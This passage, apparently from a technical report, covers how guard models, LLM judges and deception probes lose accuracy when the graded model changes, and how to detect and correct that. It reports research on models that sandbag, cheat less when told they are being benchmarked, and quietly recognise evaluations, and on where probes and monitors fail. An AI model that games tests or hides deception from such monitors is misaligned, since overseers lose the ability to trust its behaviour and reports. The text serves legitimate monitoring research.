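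Low accuracy is also expected on this sample because some of the attacks generate thousands of responses per request, so a good part of the sample consists of harmless responses that StrongREJECT mistakenly rated as harmful. Similar judges may well make the same mistake. The labels also follow one particular standard, under which a response could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. Llama Guard 3 has its own content policy, so some of its apparent errors may come from differences between that policy and the labeling standard.

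The hard cases still matter a great deal in research on attacks, where every reported success is a response that a judge flagged. When the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of its flags that were correct, the attack that had ranked first in one comparison fell to last.

Using several judges wasn't a reliable remedy. On some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

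### A change of style

A new model may give much the same information as the old one in a different style, and the difference in style alone can change a judge's verdicts. For *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human annotators who had not seen the original labels gave the rewritten responses the same labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses that each judge labelled safe.

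| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Each response is worth 2 points here, so WildGuard missed five more harmful responses when they were written as stories, and the HarmBench classifier missed twelve more. Llama Guard 3 caught the harmful stories but raised three more false alarms on harmless ones. The other three judges raised fewer false alarms on stories, which suggests they had become more lenient towards stories in general. A lower threshold might catch some of the harmful stories they missed.

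A model update rarely turns every answer into a story, so these figures probably overstate the effect of a typical update. The results for bullet points and news reports are more realistic, and only the HarmBench classifier got much worse on those. But a test on the original responses would not have revealed these problems. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 did almost equally well on the original responses, yet of the two, only WildGuard had trouble with stories.

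### Confidence across response models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that guard models' performance varied widely with the chatbot being graded. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, they tested nine guard models on responses from ten chatbots of the time. They measured F1 and calibration error, the typical gap between a guard model's confidence and its accuracy. The table gives the range across the ten chatbots for four of the guard models.

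| Guard model | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| First Llama Guard | 44–75 | 0.11–0.49 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60–91 | 0.17–0.37 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 31–89 | 0.22–0.41 |
| WildGuard | 80–95 | 0.09–0.37 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that some guard models were trained on responses from too few models. Llama Guard was trained on Llama's responses and Aegis-Guard on Mistral's, while WildGuard's training data came from a wider mix of models. WildGuard's F1 scores also fall within a narrower range, which fits this explanation.

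However, the first Llama Guard had its lowest F1 on responses from Llama 2, which should have been the most familiar. Eight of the nine guard models did worst on Llama 2. This is more likely because Llama 2 gave few harmful responses, since F1 tends to fall when harmful cases are rare. Part of the variation in the table therefore probably comes from differences in the share of responses that were harmful.

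The researchers also tried to correct the confidence scores with temperature scaling, which adjusts a probability p using one fitted number, T:

$$p_T=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875. The adjustment makes an overconfident guard model less confident but never changes which label scores highest. The researchers fitted T on one small dataset and applied it to others. Average calibration error on responses fell for eight of the nine guard models, but by at most 0.033. It rose from 0.114 to 0.145 for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. A single value of T fitted on old data evidently can't correct errors that vary with which model wrote the responses.

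### Reasoning traces and agent transcripts

Newer models also produce kinds of text that older guard models weren't trained on, such as the long chains of reasoning that many write before they answer. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that moderation tools trained on questions and answers perform poorly on these reasoning traces, and cites evidence that the traces often contain more unsafe content than the final answers. A company that runs its guard model only on final answers may not notice either problem.

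*BraveGuard* (2026) reports that guard models built for prompts or dialogue often had very low sensitivity on long records of agents using computers, as they did in UniGuard's agent tests. Further training on such records made three guard models better than both guard models without that training and general LLM judges. This improvement held across the several language models used to run the agents.

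An easier workaround is to split the record into single exchanges. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested chat guard models this way, having each model label every exchange and counting the whole record as unsafe if any exchange was labeled unsafe. False alarms add up under this rule, as they do in RealToxicityPrompts when the result depends on the worst of 25 continuations. A threshold that worked for single replies is therefore probably too low for long transcripts.

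Some classifiers read a model's internal representations instead of its text, and an update can change those representations even when the text looks the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studies this problem with simulated changes rather than real updates.

### When Perspective changed

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) rescored old texts to measure the effect of Jigsaw's unannounced retraining of Perspective. The first texts were from RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores date from 2020 or earlier. In the published data, 21,744 prompts scored above 0.5, but only 11,676 did in February 2023. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, although its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

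The text of the prompts had not changed. The new scores may well have been better, since many of the prompts no longer scored as toxic contained words such as "black" and "white", and some contained foreign names or technical jargon. Several of the prompts whose scores rose most contained slurs. An update can therefore make a grader more accurate and still invalidate comparisons with earlier results.

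The researchers then rescored saved outputs from 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that regularly adds new models. HELM had scored each model's outputs when the model was added, so the scores came from different versions of Perspective. After rescoring, the share of outputs labelled toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, counting from the least toxic, after its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Most of the other changes were small, but the benchmark was only about six months old. Anyone who compared an early model with a late one was partly comparing two versions of Perspective.

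Mixing old and new scores caused a less obvious error. Researchers often kept the published labels for the prompts but scored the models' continuations with the current version of Perspective. Many prompts labeled "toxic" were mild by the current version's scores, so they tended to lead to milder text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, only the harsher ones remained in the toxic group, and the models' measured toxicity on that group rose. Studies that used the old labels had therefore made models look safer than they would have if the same version had scored both prompts and continuations.

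Scores changed even for UDDIA, a method published only months earlier for making language models less toxic. The average worst-case toxicity of the same outputs fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, and the researchers found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change.

### Unpinned graders today

A grader is pinned if users can call an exact version that never changes. Many current services instead offer a name that points to whichever version the provider is running at the time. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's moderation service, which people call as omni-moderation-latest. A study that reports only that name doesn't identify which version it used.

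The version of a finished product can be even harder to identify. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) tested two AI tools twice, seven weeks apart, on the same 12 classification tasks. Coteach, an AI tool for teachers, got nine right the first time and six the second. The researchers couldn't tell whether an update was responsible because there was no public version information. Gemini, which was known to have been updated between the tests, got seven right both times, but not the same seven. With only 12 tasks, random variation could explain much of this, but the Gemini result still shows why an unchanged total is weak evidence that a grader hasn't changed.

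LLM judges are especially exposed because their providers release new versions so often. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The set included five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider. All five updates changed the average score by more than chance could explain:

| Update | Change in average score |
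|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average score fall by 133 points, even though their writing hadn't got worse. Correlation with human scores, a common check of a judge, wouldn't have revealed the drop, because it ignores a general shift up or down. It was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6. Quadratically weighted kappa, another common check, also depends on how far the judge's scores are from the human scores, and it fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

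A newer version isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of the MiniMax model as judges of paired answers. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points from one release to the next, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Three ways a new version can differ

A change in the average is fairly easy to correct, but updates can do worse damage. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe the score that version v of a judge gives to a text x as

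$$s_v(x)=g_v\big(w_v\cdot z(x)+b_v\big)$$

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is a general offset, and g turns the total into a score. If only the offset changes, all the scores move up or down together and the texts keep their order. If the weights change, some texts swap places, and no adjustment to the old scores can reproduce the new order. If g becomes nearly flat, almost every text gets the same score, and the judge is useless for that task.

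The test compared how old and new versions of three open models scored research proposals in machine learning. The last column subtracts the changes that would have occurred if the same version had scored the proposals twice.

| Update | Change in average, in standard deviations | Top 30% of proposals replaced | Replaced beyond rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
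| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Of the three updates, Gemma's had the smallest change in the average and by far the largest reordering. The new version was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the average. Anyone who checked only the average would have concluded that this update was the safest.

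The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so a person reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the problem didn't occur when the same model reviewed code.

Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen update as mainly a change of offset. That seems to understate the change, because the two Qwen versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself on a rerun, which is a sign of reordering under Zhang and Yang's own test. A team that uses Qwen to select proposals should probably rescore them all rather than adjust the old scores.

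### Pinned versions

The simplest protection against updates is to call a dated version of the grader, or to download an open model and keep the file. A complete record also includes the prompt, the sampling settings, the threshold and the date, because a grader can change even when its model doesn't. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to tell a change in the graded system from a change in the judge, includes a test in which the judge model stays the same and only its scoring instructions become stricter.

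The evaluation record should also include the judge's raw output and the rule for reading it. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software recorded "A" as the winner whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict. It didn't log how often this happened, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of their result came from the judges. EleutherAI's evaluation software, which Hartmann and colleagues recommend as an example to follow, gives every test a version number. Contributors must raise it whenever a change means that new scores can't be compared with old ones.

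A judge pinned to one model version can still change its verdicts between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two pinned versions of Claude Sonnet repeatedly on the same benchmark. One changed its verdict on 5.16% of items between runs and the other on 14.71%. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 changed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in the ranking. A team needs to know how much verdicts vary between runs of the same version before it attributes a small change to a new one.

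Providers also withdraw old versions. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. Downloaded models avoid this risk, which is one reason Hartmann and colleagues prefer them for new projects.

A classifier pinned to one version keeps its old faults and doesn't learn new slurs or code words. A researcher can reasonably pin a grader for the length of a study, but a moderation team will often want the update. A company that needs both comparable figures and the update can run the two versions side by side for a while and use the overlap to connect the old figures with the new ones.

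### Reference texts

When a grader can change without notice, users can check for changes by rescoring a fixed set of texts on a schedule. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a benchmark like HELM do this every time it adds a model. If the scores have changed, the benchmark should also rescore all the earlier models' outputs. This requires saved copies of those outputs, so Pozzobon and colleagues also ask researchers to publish them.

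Detecting a change requires only each text's old and new scores, not human labels. The number of texts needed depends on the size of the change that matters. Suppose the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 50 points. The average difference over 20 essays then has a standard error of about 11 points, so a shift of 133 is obvious and a shift of 19 is easy to miss. With 100 essays, the standard error is 5 points. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five updates reliably, and the smallest one needed about 100.

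The average isn't the only thing to compare. Zhang and Yang propose checking the reference texts in a fixed order:

1. If more than half of the texts get the same score, or the judge barely separates good texts from flawed ones, don't use the new version.
2. If the order of the texts has changed by more than rerun noise, rescore everything or keep the old version.
3. If only the general level has moved, adjust the scores.

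They estimate that this takes about 200 calls to the judge, a small effort compared with discovering the problem later. They chose the cut-offs after seeing some of their data, so the exact values need testing elsewhere. When they applied the procedure to the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it indicated a change of level. A larger set of proposals confirmed this, but the 48 reference texts had understated the change, at 0.45 standard deviations rather than 0.73. For Gemma, the reference texts had overstated it. Reference texts are therefore better for identifying the kind of change than for measuring its exact size, unless they closely resemble the texts the judge normally grades.

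With human scores for the reference texts, developers can correct the new version's scores as well as detect that they differ. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to adjust each version separately, which reduced the false drop of 133 points between the two Sonnet versions to 0.1 on average. The adjustment didn't make the judges good at grading individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before adjustment. Afterwards it still got about a quarter wrong, failing 10% that should have passed and passing 16% that should have failed.

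### Fresh labels for each new model

When a company changes its chatbot, it needs people to label some of the new responses to check whether its safety classifier still works on them. Scores on reference texts can't show that the classifier is failing, because none of those texts come from the new chatbot. A pinned guard model would give them the same scores before and after the change, even if it missed half of the new chatbot's unsafe responses.

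Those labels should cover both responses that the guard model passed and responses it flagged. If people check only the flags, as in the Coin Flip audit, the company learns what share of the flags are right but not how much the guard model misses. The sample should also include any new kinds of output the model produces, such as reasoning traces or records of tool use, with enough of each to judge them separately.

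If the labels show a problem, the company may not have to start again. Singh and colleagues found that continuing to train an existing judge on the new models' answers gave a better balance between old and new answers than training on either kind alone. This suits a company that runs several generations of a model at once.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, leave the classifier unchanged and add a small component that uses the classifier's internal representations to estimate when a label is likely to be wrong under the company's own policy. The component corrects the labels with the highest estimated chance of error. In a simulated deployment, this repaired most episodes of drift without retraining the classifier, and they reserved retraining for the rest. They simulated drift with new categories of harmful content, so the method still needs to be tested on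 changes to the chatbot itself.

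## Using a deception probe for another kind of deception or another model

A probe reads a model's activations instead of its text, so a new chatbot can make the probe useless, whereas it might only make a guard model less accurate. Researchers still hope to detect deception with probes, because a model that writes a convincing lie may represent internally that it is lying. To be useful, a probe has to work on kinds of lies that its builders didn't collect examples of, and preferably keep working after the model's next update.

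### How to train a deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described a widely used method in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied it to Gemma 2 9B in four steps:

1. Take about 200 simple statements, some true and some false, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Feed each statement to the model twice as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The two instructions are called an instruction pair.
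3. Record the activations at one layer, here layer 20, for every token of the statement except the last five, and average them.
4. Fit a weight for each number in the averaged activations, so that the weighted sum predicts which instruction came first.

With x for the averaged activations, w for the weights and b for an offset, the probe's estimate that a response is deceptive is

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

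The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on the component of x along that direction. The developer then sets a threshold, often the score that only 1% of honest responses reach.

With the last five tokens left out, the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest". The two versions then differ only in the instruction, and Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probe learns to detect an intention to deceive. But it could also learn to detect something less useful, such as the word "deceptive" in the prompt. Only tests on other data can show which it learned.

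The usual measure in such tests is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Ten kinds of test

Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own responses. In some, the model lied under pressure from a role it was given, and in one it deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). A probe built with the default instruction pair had scored above 0.96 on sandbagging in Goldowsky-Dill's study of a different model, but with Gemma the score was 0.518, barely better than chance. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the score was 0.374, which means the probe usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than lies.

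The researchers then tried 57 other instruction pairs. Sixteen described particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The rest varied the wording or described harmless behaviour such as joking.

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default instruction pair | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

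The gains from using alternative probes were very uneven. A probe for lying under pressure raised one score from 0.374 to 0.697, and a concealment probe raised the sandbagging score to 0.657. On a dataset where the default probe already scored 0.984, the best alternative scored 0.985.

To find out which choices mattered, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, statements, layers and selections of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and 71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. None of the other three choices explained more than 3% in the first model. But these shares depend on the options tried. The researchers compared only three layers and twelve sets of simple facts, while their instructions ranged from forgery to jokes. More varied training examples might have explained more of the variation.

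In one test case, Gemma was told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. Gemma answered truthfully, but the default general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may react when a model departs from what its role calls for, even by telling the truth.

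### Choosing the probe afterwards

The gain of 0.108 overstates what a developer could get, partly because of chance. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the best of the 16 will score about 0.75 on average, although it is no better than the others.

Most of the gain isn't due to chance. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a randomly picked probe.

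A bigger problem is that picking the best probe requires labelled examples of the deception in question. A developer who had those could train a probe on them directly, and probes trained that way scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. In real use, the developer also doesn't know which kind of deception will come next.

A fairer test is to choose the probe by its name, before seeing any results. Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception and tested the matching probe on it. The matching probe beat the default probe on 12 of the 16 datasets and was among the top three probes on 8, compared with about 3 expected from choosing at random. Matching therefore helps, but not reliably. The lies were also prompted, and probably resemble the training examples more than unprompted lies would.

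The comparison also disadvantaged the general probe. The researchers chose it using 150 examples from three of the ten datasets. None of the three came from MASK, a benchmark of lies told under pressure that supplied five of the ten. With more varied examples, they might have chosen a better general probe, so the real advantage of matching is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

### The right information and the wrong direction

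A probe can fail on a new kind of deception because the model's activations contain no sign of it, or because the probe learned to detect the wrong thing. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found strong evidence for the second explanation in Llama 3.1 8B.

A probe trained on role-playing scenarios scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about concealing insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging. New probes trained on labels from these three datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, using only 100 principal components of the activations, the directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. Those components therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses in all three datasets.

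A probe can miss information that the activations contain. Suppose the activations are just two numbers, one that rises with theatrical language and one that rises with deception. If the deceptive answers in the role-playing data are also more theatrical, a probe can do well on that data by putting most of its weight on the first number. That number is useless in a report about share trading, so the probe fails even though the second number still separates lies from honest answers.

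The original probe used the full activations, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with those of the new probes. For a closer test, Yoo and Skapars again fitted the weights on role-playing labels alone, but only on a few components selected using labels from the test dataset. With 8 to 15 components on average, the harder insider trading score rose from 0.706 to 0.929 and the sandbagging score from 0.606 to 0.832, so the role-playing labels were good enough once the misleading components were removed.

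That selection requires labels from the new setting, which a developer may not have. To avoid this, the researchers had a language model describe each component based on the role-playing responses that scored highest and lowest on it, then rate how well the component would apply elsewhere. Using the 19 top-rated components raised the harder insider trading score to 0.881 but the sandbagging score only to 0.662.

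The study covers one model and one training dataset. High scores for probes trained on the test datasets don't prove that the model has a general representation of deception, because those probes may have learned accidental features of their own datasets, as the role-playing probe did.

### Why the weights don't fit another model

A probe for a model with 3,584 activations per layer has 3,584 weights, so it can't produce a score for a model with 4,096. Matching sizes wouldn't solve the problem, because nothing in training makes the thousandth activation mean the same thing in two separately trained models.

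Imagine a second model whose activations are a rotated copy of the first's, x′ = Rx, and whose later layers undo the rotation. The two models write identical text, but the old probe now computes w·Rx instead of w·x, which can be a completely different number. The correct weights for the second model are Rw, because

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rx)=w\cdot x$$

If two models differed only by a rotation R, a developer who knew R could translate the probe from one to the other. Real models differ by more than a rotation, but running the same texts through both models can give an approximate translation.

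Models trained further from the same base model are much more similar to each other. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites Anthropic research on models with deliberately hidden harmful behaviour. Directions that detected this behaviour generalised well between models with the same base, but not between models with different bases.

### Probes after an update

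Most tests of whether probes still work after a model is updated use probes for harmful requests and similar properties, not deception. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on two small open models, changed the models in twelve ways and scored the unchanged probes again. Each change was either fine-tuning or quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases after quantisation and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method.

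Across all the updates, drops of this size occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for those that detect harmful requests and 8% for those that detect requests a model should refuse.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was usually still in the activations. Duan also repaired the old probes without any labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, by a lenient standard that counted recovering half of the lost AUROC as success. The repaired probes for personal information were about as good as before. To repair probes this way, a developer has to keep the old model or its saved activations.

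Tsatsos got better results without any repair. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, so it couldn't affect the score.

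The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used prompts from XSTest, a set of dangerous requests and harmless ones with similar wording, and Duan's most stable probe used the same set. Training may preserve some distinctions better than others.

Deception could be one of the concepts that are less stable across versions of a model. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether probes for a text's authorship transfer between base models and their finished versions. The probes transferred with little loss when they read activations at the text, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. The second result may be more relevant to deception probes, because they read the model's own answer. None of these studies moved a deception probe from one version of a model to the next, and that experiment is badly needed.

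### The threshold can fail first

A model update can leave AUROC almost unchanged and still make a probe unusable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At a million harmless prompts a day, that would raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to about 150,000. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

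AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that 1% of them reach is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If all scores then rise by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts will reach the same threshold.

The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. Of the other nine, it doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the format of the prompts, so the reason for the contrast is unclear.

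Resetting the probe's threshold after a model update takes little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that 1% of the prompts reached. This required no new labels, and in the first nine comparisons it brought the false alarm rate back to within about 4% of its target. A new threshold can't correct a probe whose direction is wrong, so a developer also needs some labelled positives to check how many the probe still detects.

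The threshold can also fail on new prompts. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark.

### Misuse probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has used probes in production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Training on very long prompts takes a lot of compute, so they trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in per cent.

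| Grader | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Attention probe, best run of ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

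The simple linear probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages token scores over the whole prompt. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1, the average is still about −1. Using only the highest-scoring tokens catches the request, but it can also flag harmless prompts, because a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will usually score high by chance.

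The compromise in the third row is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. It scores each run of ten tokens and takes the highest score. This did nearly as well as training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the probe's score for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to the language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. It cost far less than running the language model on every case.

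This is good evidence that developers can make probes work outside their training data if they know which change to expect and test for it. Deception is harder because examples of it are harder to label. A security expert can read a request and decide whether it asks for an attack, but nobody can label a false statement as a lie without knowing whether the model had the right answer.

### Staged lies as labels

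Researchers usually get labelled examples of deception by telling a model to lie or giving it a role in which lying is expected. But a model that lies on instruction is doing what its user wants, unlike one that hides something from its user, so the activations may differ. There are too few confirmed examples of spontaneous deception to measure how well a probe trained on staged deception transfers to it.

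Recent models also often recognise staged situations. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the AI policy institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Researchers therefore can't remove the affected examples just by searching the transcripts for comments about being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

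A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined internal activity during behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43% of transcripts that treating the situation as a test had influenced a choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36% (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). In a small experiment, peralice added one line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark, and Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of attempts to 7%. The previous version's rate hardly changed (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*).

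The effect can also make models look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did.

A deception probe can learn to detect staged scenarios instead of deception. If a developer takes deceptive examples from staged scenarios and honest ones from everyday chats, a probe that only detects "this looks like a test" would separate them very well but miss lies in everyday use. Taking both kinds of example from the same scenarios removes this shortcut. The honest examples should also include fiction and role-play, since Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe often flagged innocent stories.

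### Matched probes or one general probe

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build probes for those. This makes sense for a company with a specific concern, such as a model that hides its abilities during safety tests. The company can collect examples of that behaviour, include the harmless cases most likely to cause false alarms, and measure how well the probe works.

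The argument for a general probe is that the most serious deception may be of a kind nobody has identified, and a set of probes matched to known kinds offers no assurance against it. But a general probe currently offers little assurance either, since the default one scored below chance on one of the ten datasets.

Running several matched probes together, which Natarajan and colleagues also suggest, would cover more threats. A few might be enough, because six of their 16 probes gave very similar scores. But each probe adds false alarms. As a rough guide, if honest and deceptive scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and 1% of honest responses are flagged, a general probe with an AUROC of 0.721 would catch about 7% of lies and a matched probe with 0.797 would catch about 12%. A developer who doesn't know which lie to expect might run four matched probes, each allowed to flag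 0.25% of honest responses to stay within 1% overall. The probe that matched the lie would then catch only about 5%, though the other three might catch some of the rest.

Most of the advantage of matching therefore depends on knowing the threat in advance. A developer who knows it should build a matched probe, preferably from labelled examples of that behaviour. Running a general probe alongside it takes almost no extra compute and may catch something unexpected, but a low score from the general probe is very weak evidence that a model is being honest.

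## Correcting a grader's results with human labels

A grader that often misjudges individual responses can still give a good estimate of an overall rate, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct, if a team knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. To find out, people label a few hundred responses that the grader has also labelled, and the team uses the disagreements to correct the grader's total. The correction doesn't show which responses the grader got wrong, so it helps with measuring a model but not with blocking requests or rewarding answers.

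### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Write θ for the true share of correct answers, q₁ for the grader's sensitivity and q₀ for its specificity. The grader passes a share q₁ of the correct answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so its pass rate is

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.8, and 600 of 1,000 answers are correct. The grader passes 540 correct answers and 80 incorrect ones, so its pass rate is 62%, while the true share of correct answers is 60%.

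The raw rate is close to the true rate here only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If 10% of the answers were correct, the grader would pass 27%, and if 90% were correct, it would pass 83%. A model that improved from 10% to 90% would seem to gain 56 points instead of 80. The measured gain is 0.7 times the true gain, and this factor is Youden's J, which equals q₁ + q₀ − 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers at the same rate.

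Solving the equation for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

In the example, (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.60, which is the true rate.

Now suppose the team uses the same grader on a new model that also gets 60% right but makes more convincing mistakes, so that specificity falls to 0.6. The grader passes 540 correct answers and 160 incorrect ones, or 70% of all answers. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.70 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.71, which is 11 points too high and slightly worse than the raw rate, which was 10 points too high. Because 71% is plausible, the team would probably conclude that the new model was better than the old one.

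Specificity can fall like this even if the grader catches each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. Suppose it catches 90% of blatant mistakes and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of the old model's mistakes are blatant but only 40% of the new model's are, specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

### Confidence intervals and where to spend labels

In practice, a team can only estimate q₁ and q₀. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Leaving out some adjustments for small samples, the squared standard error is

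$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

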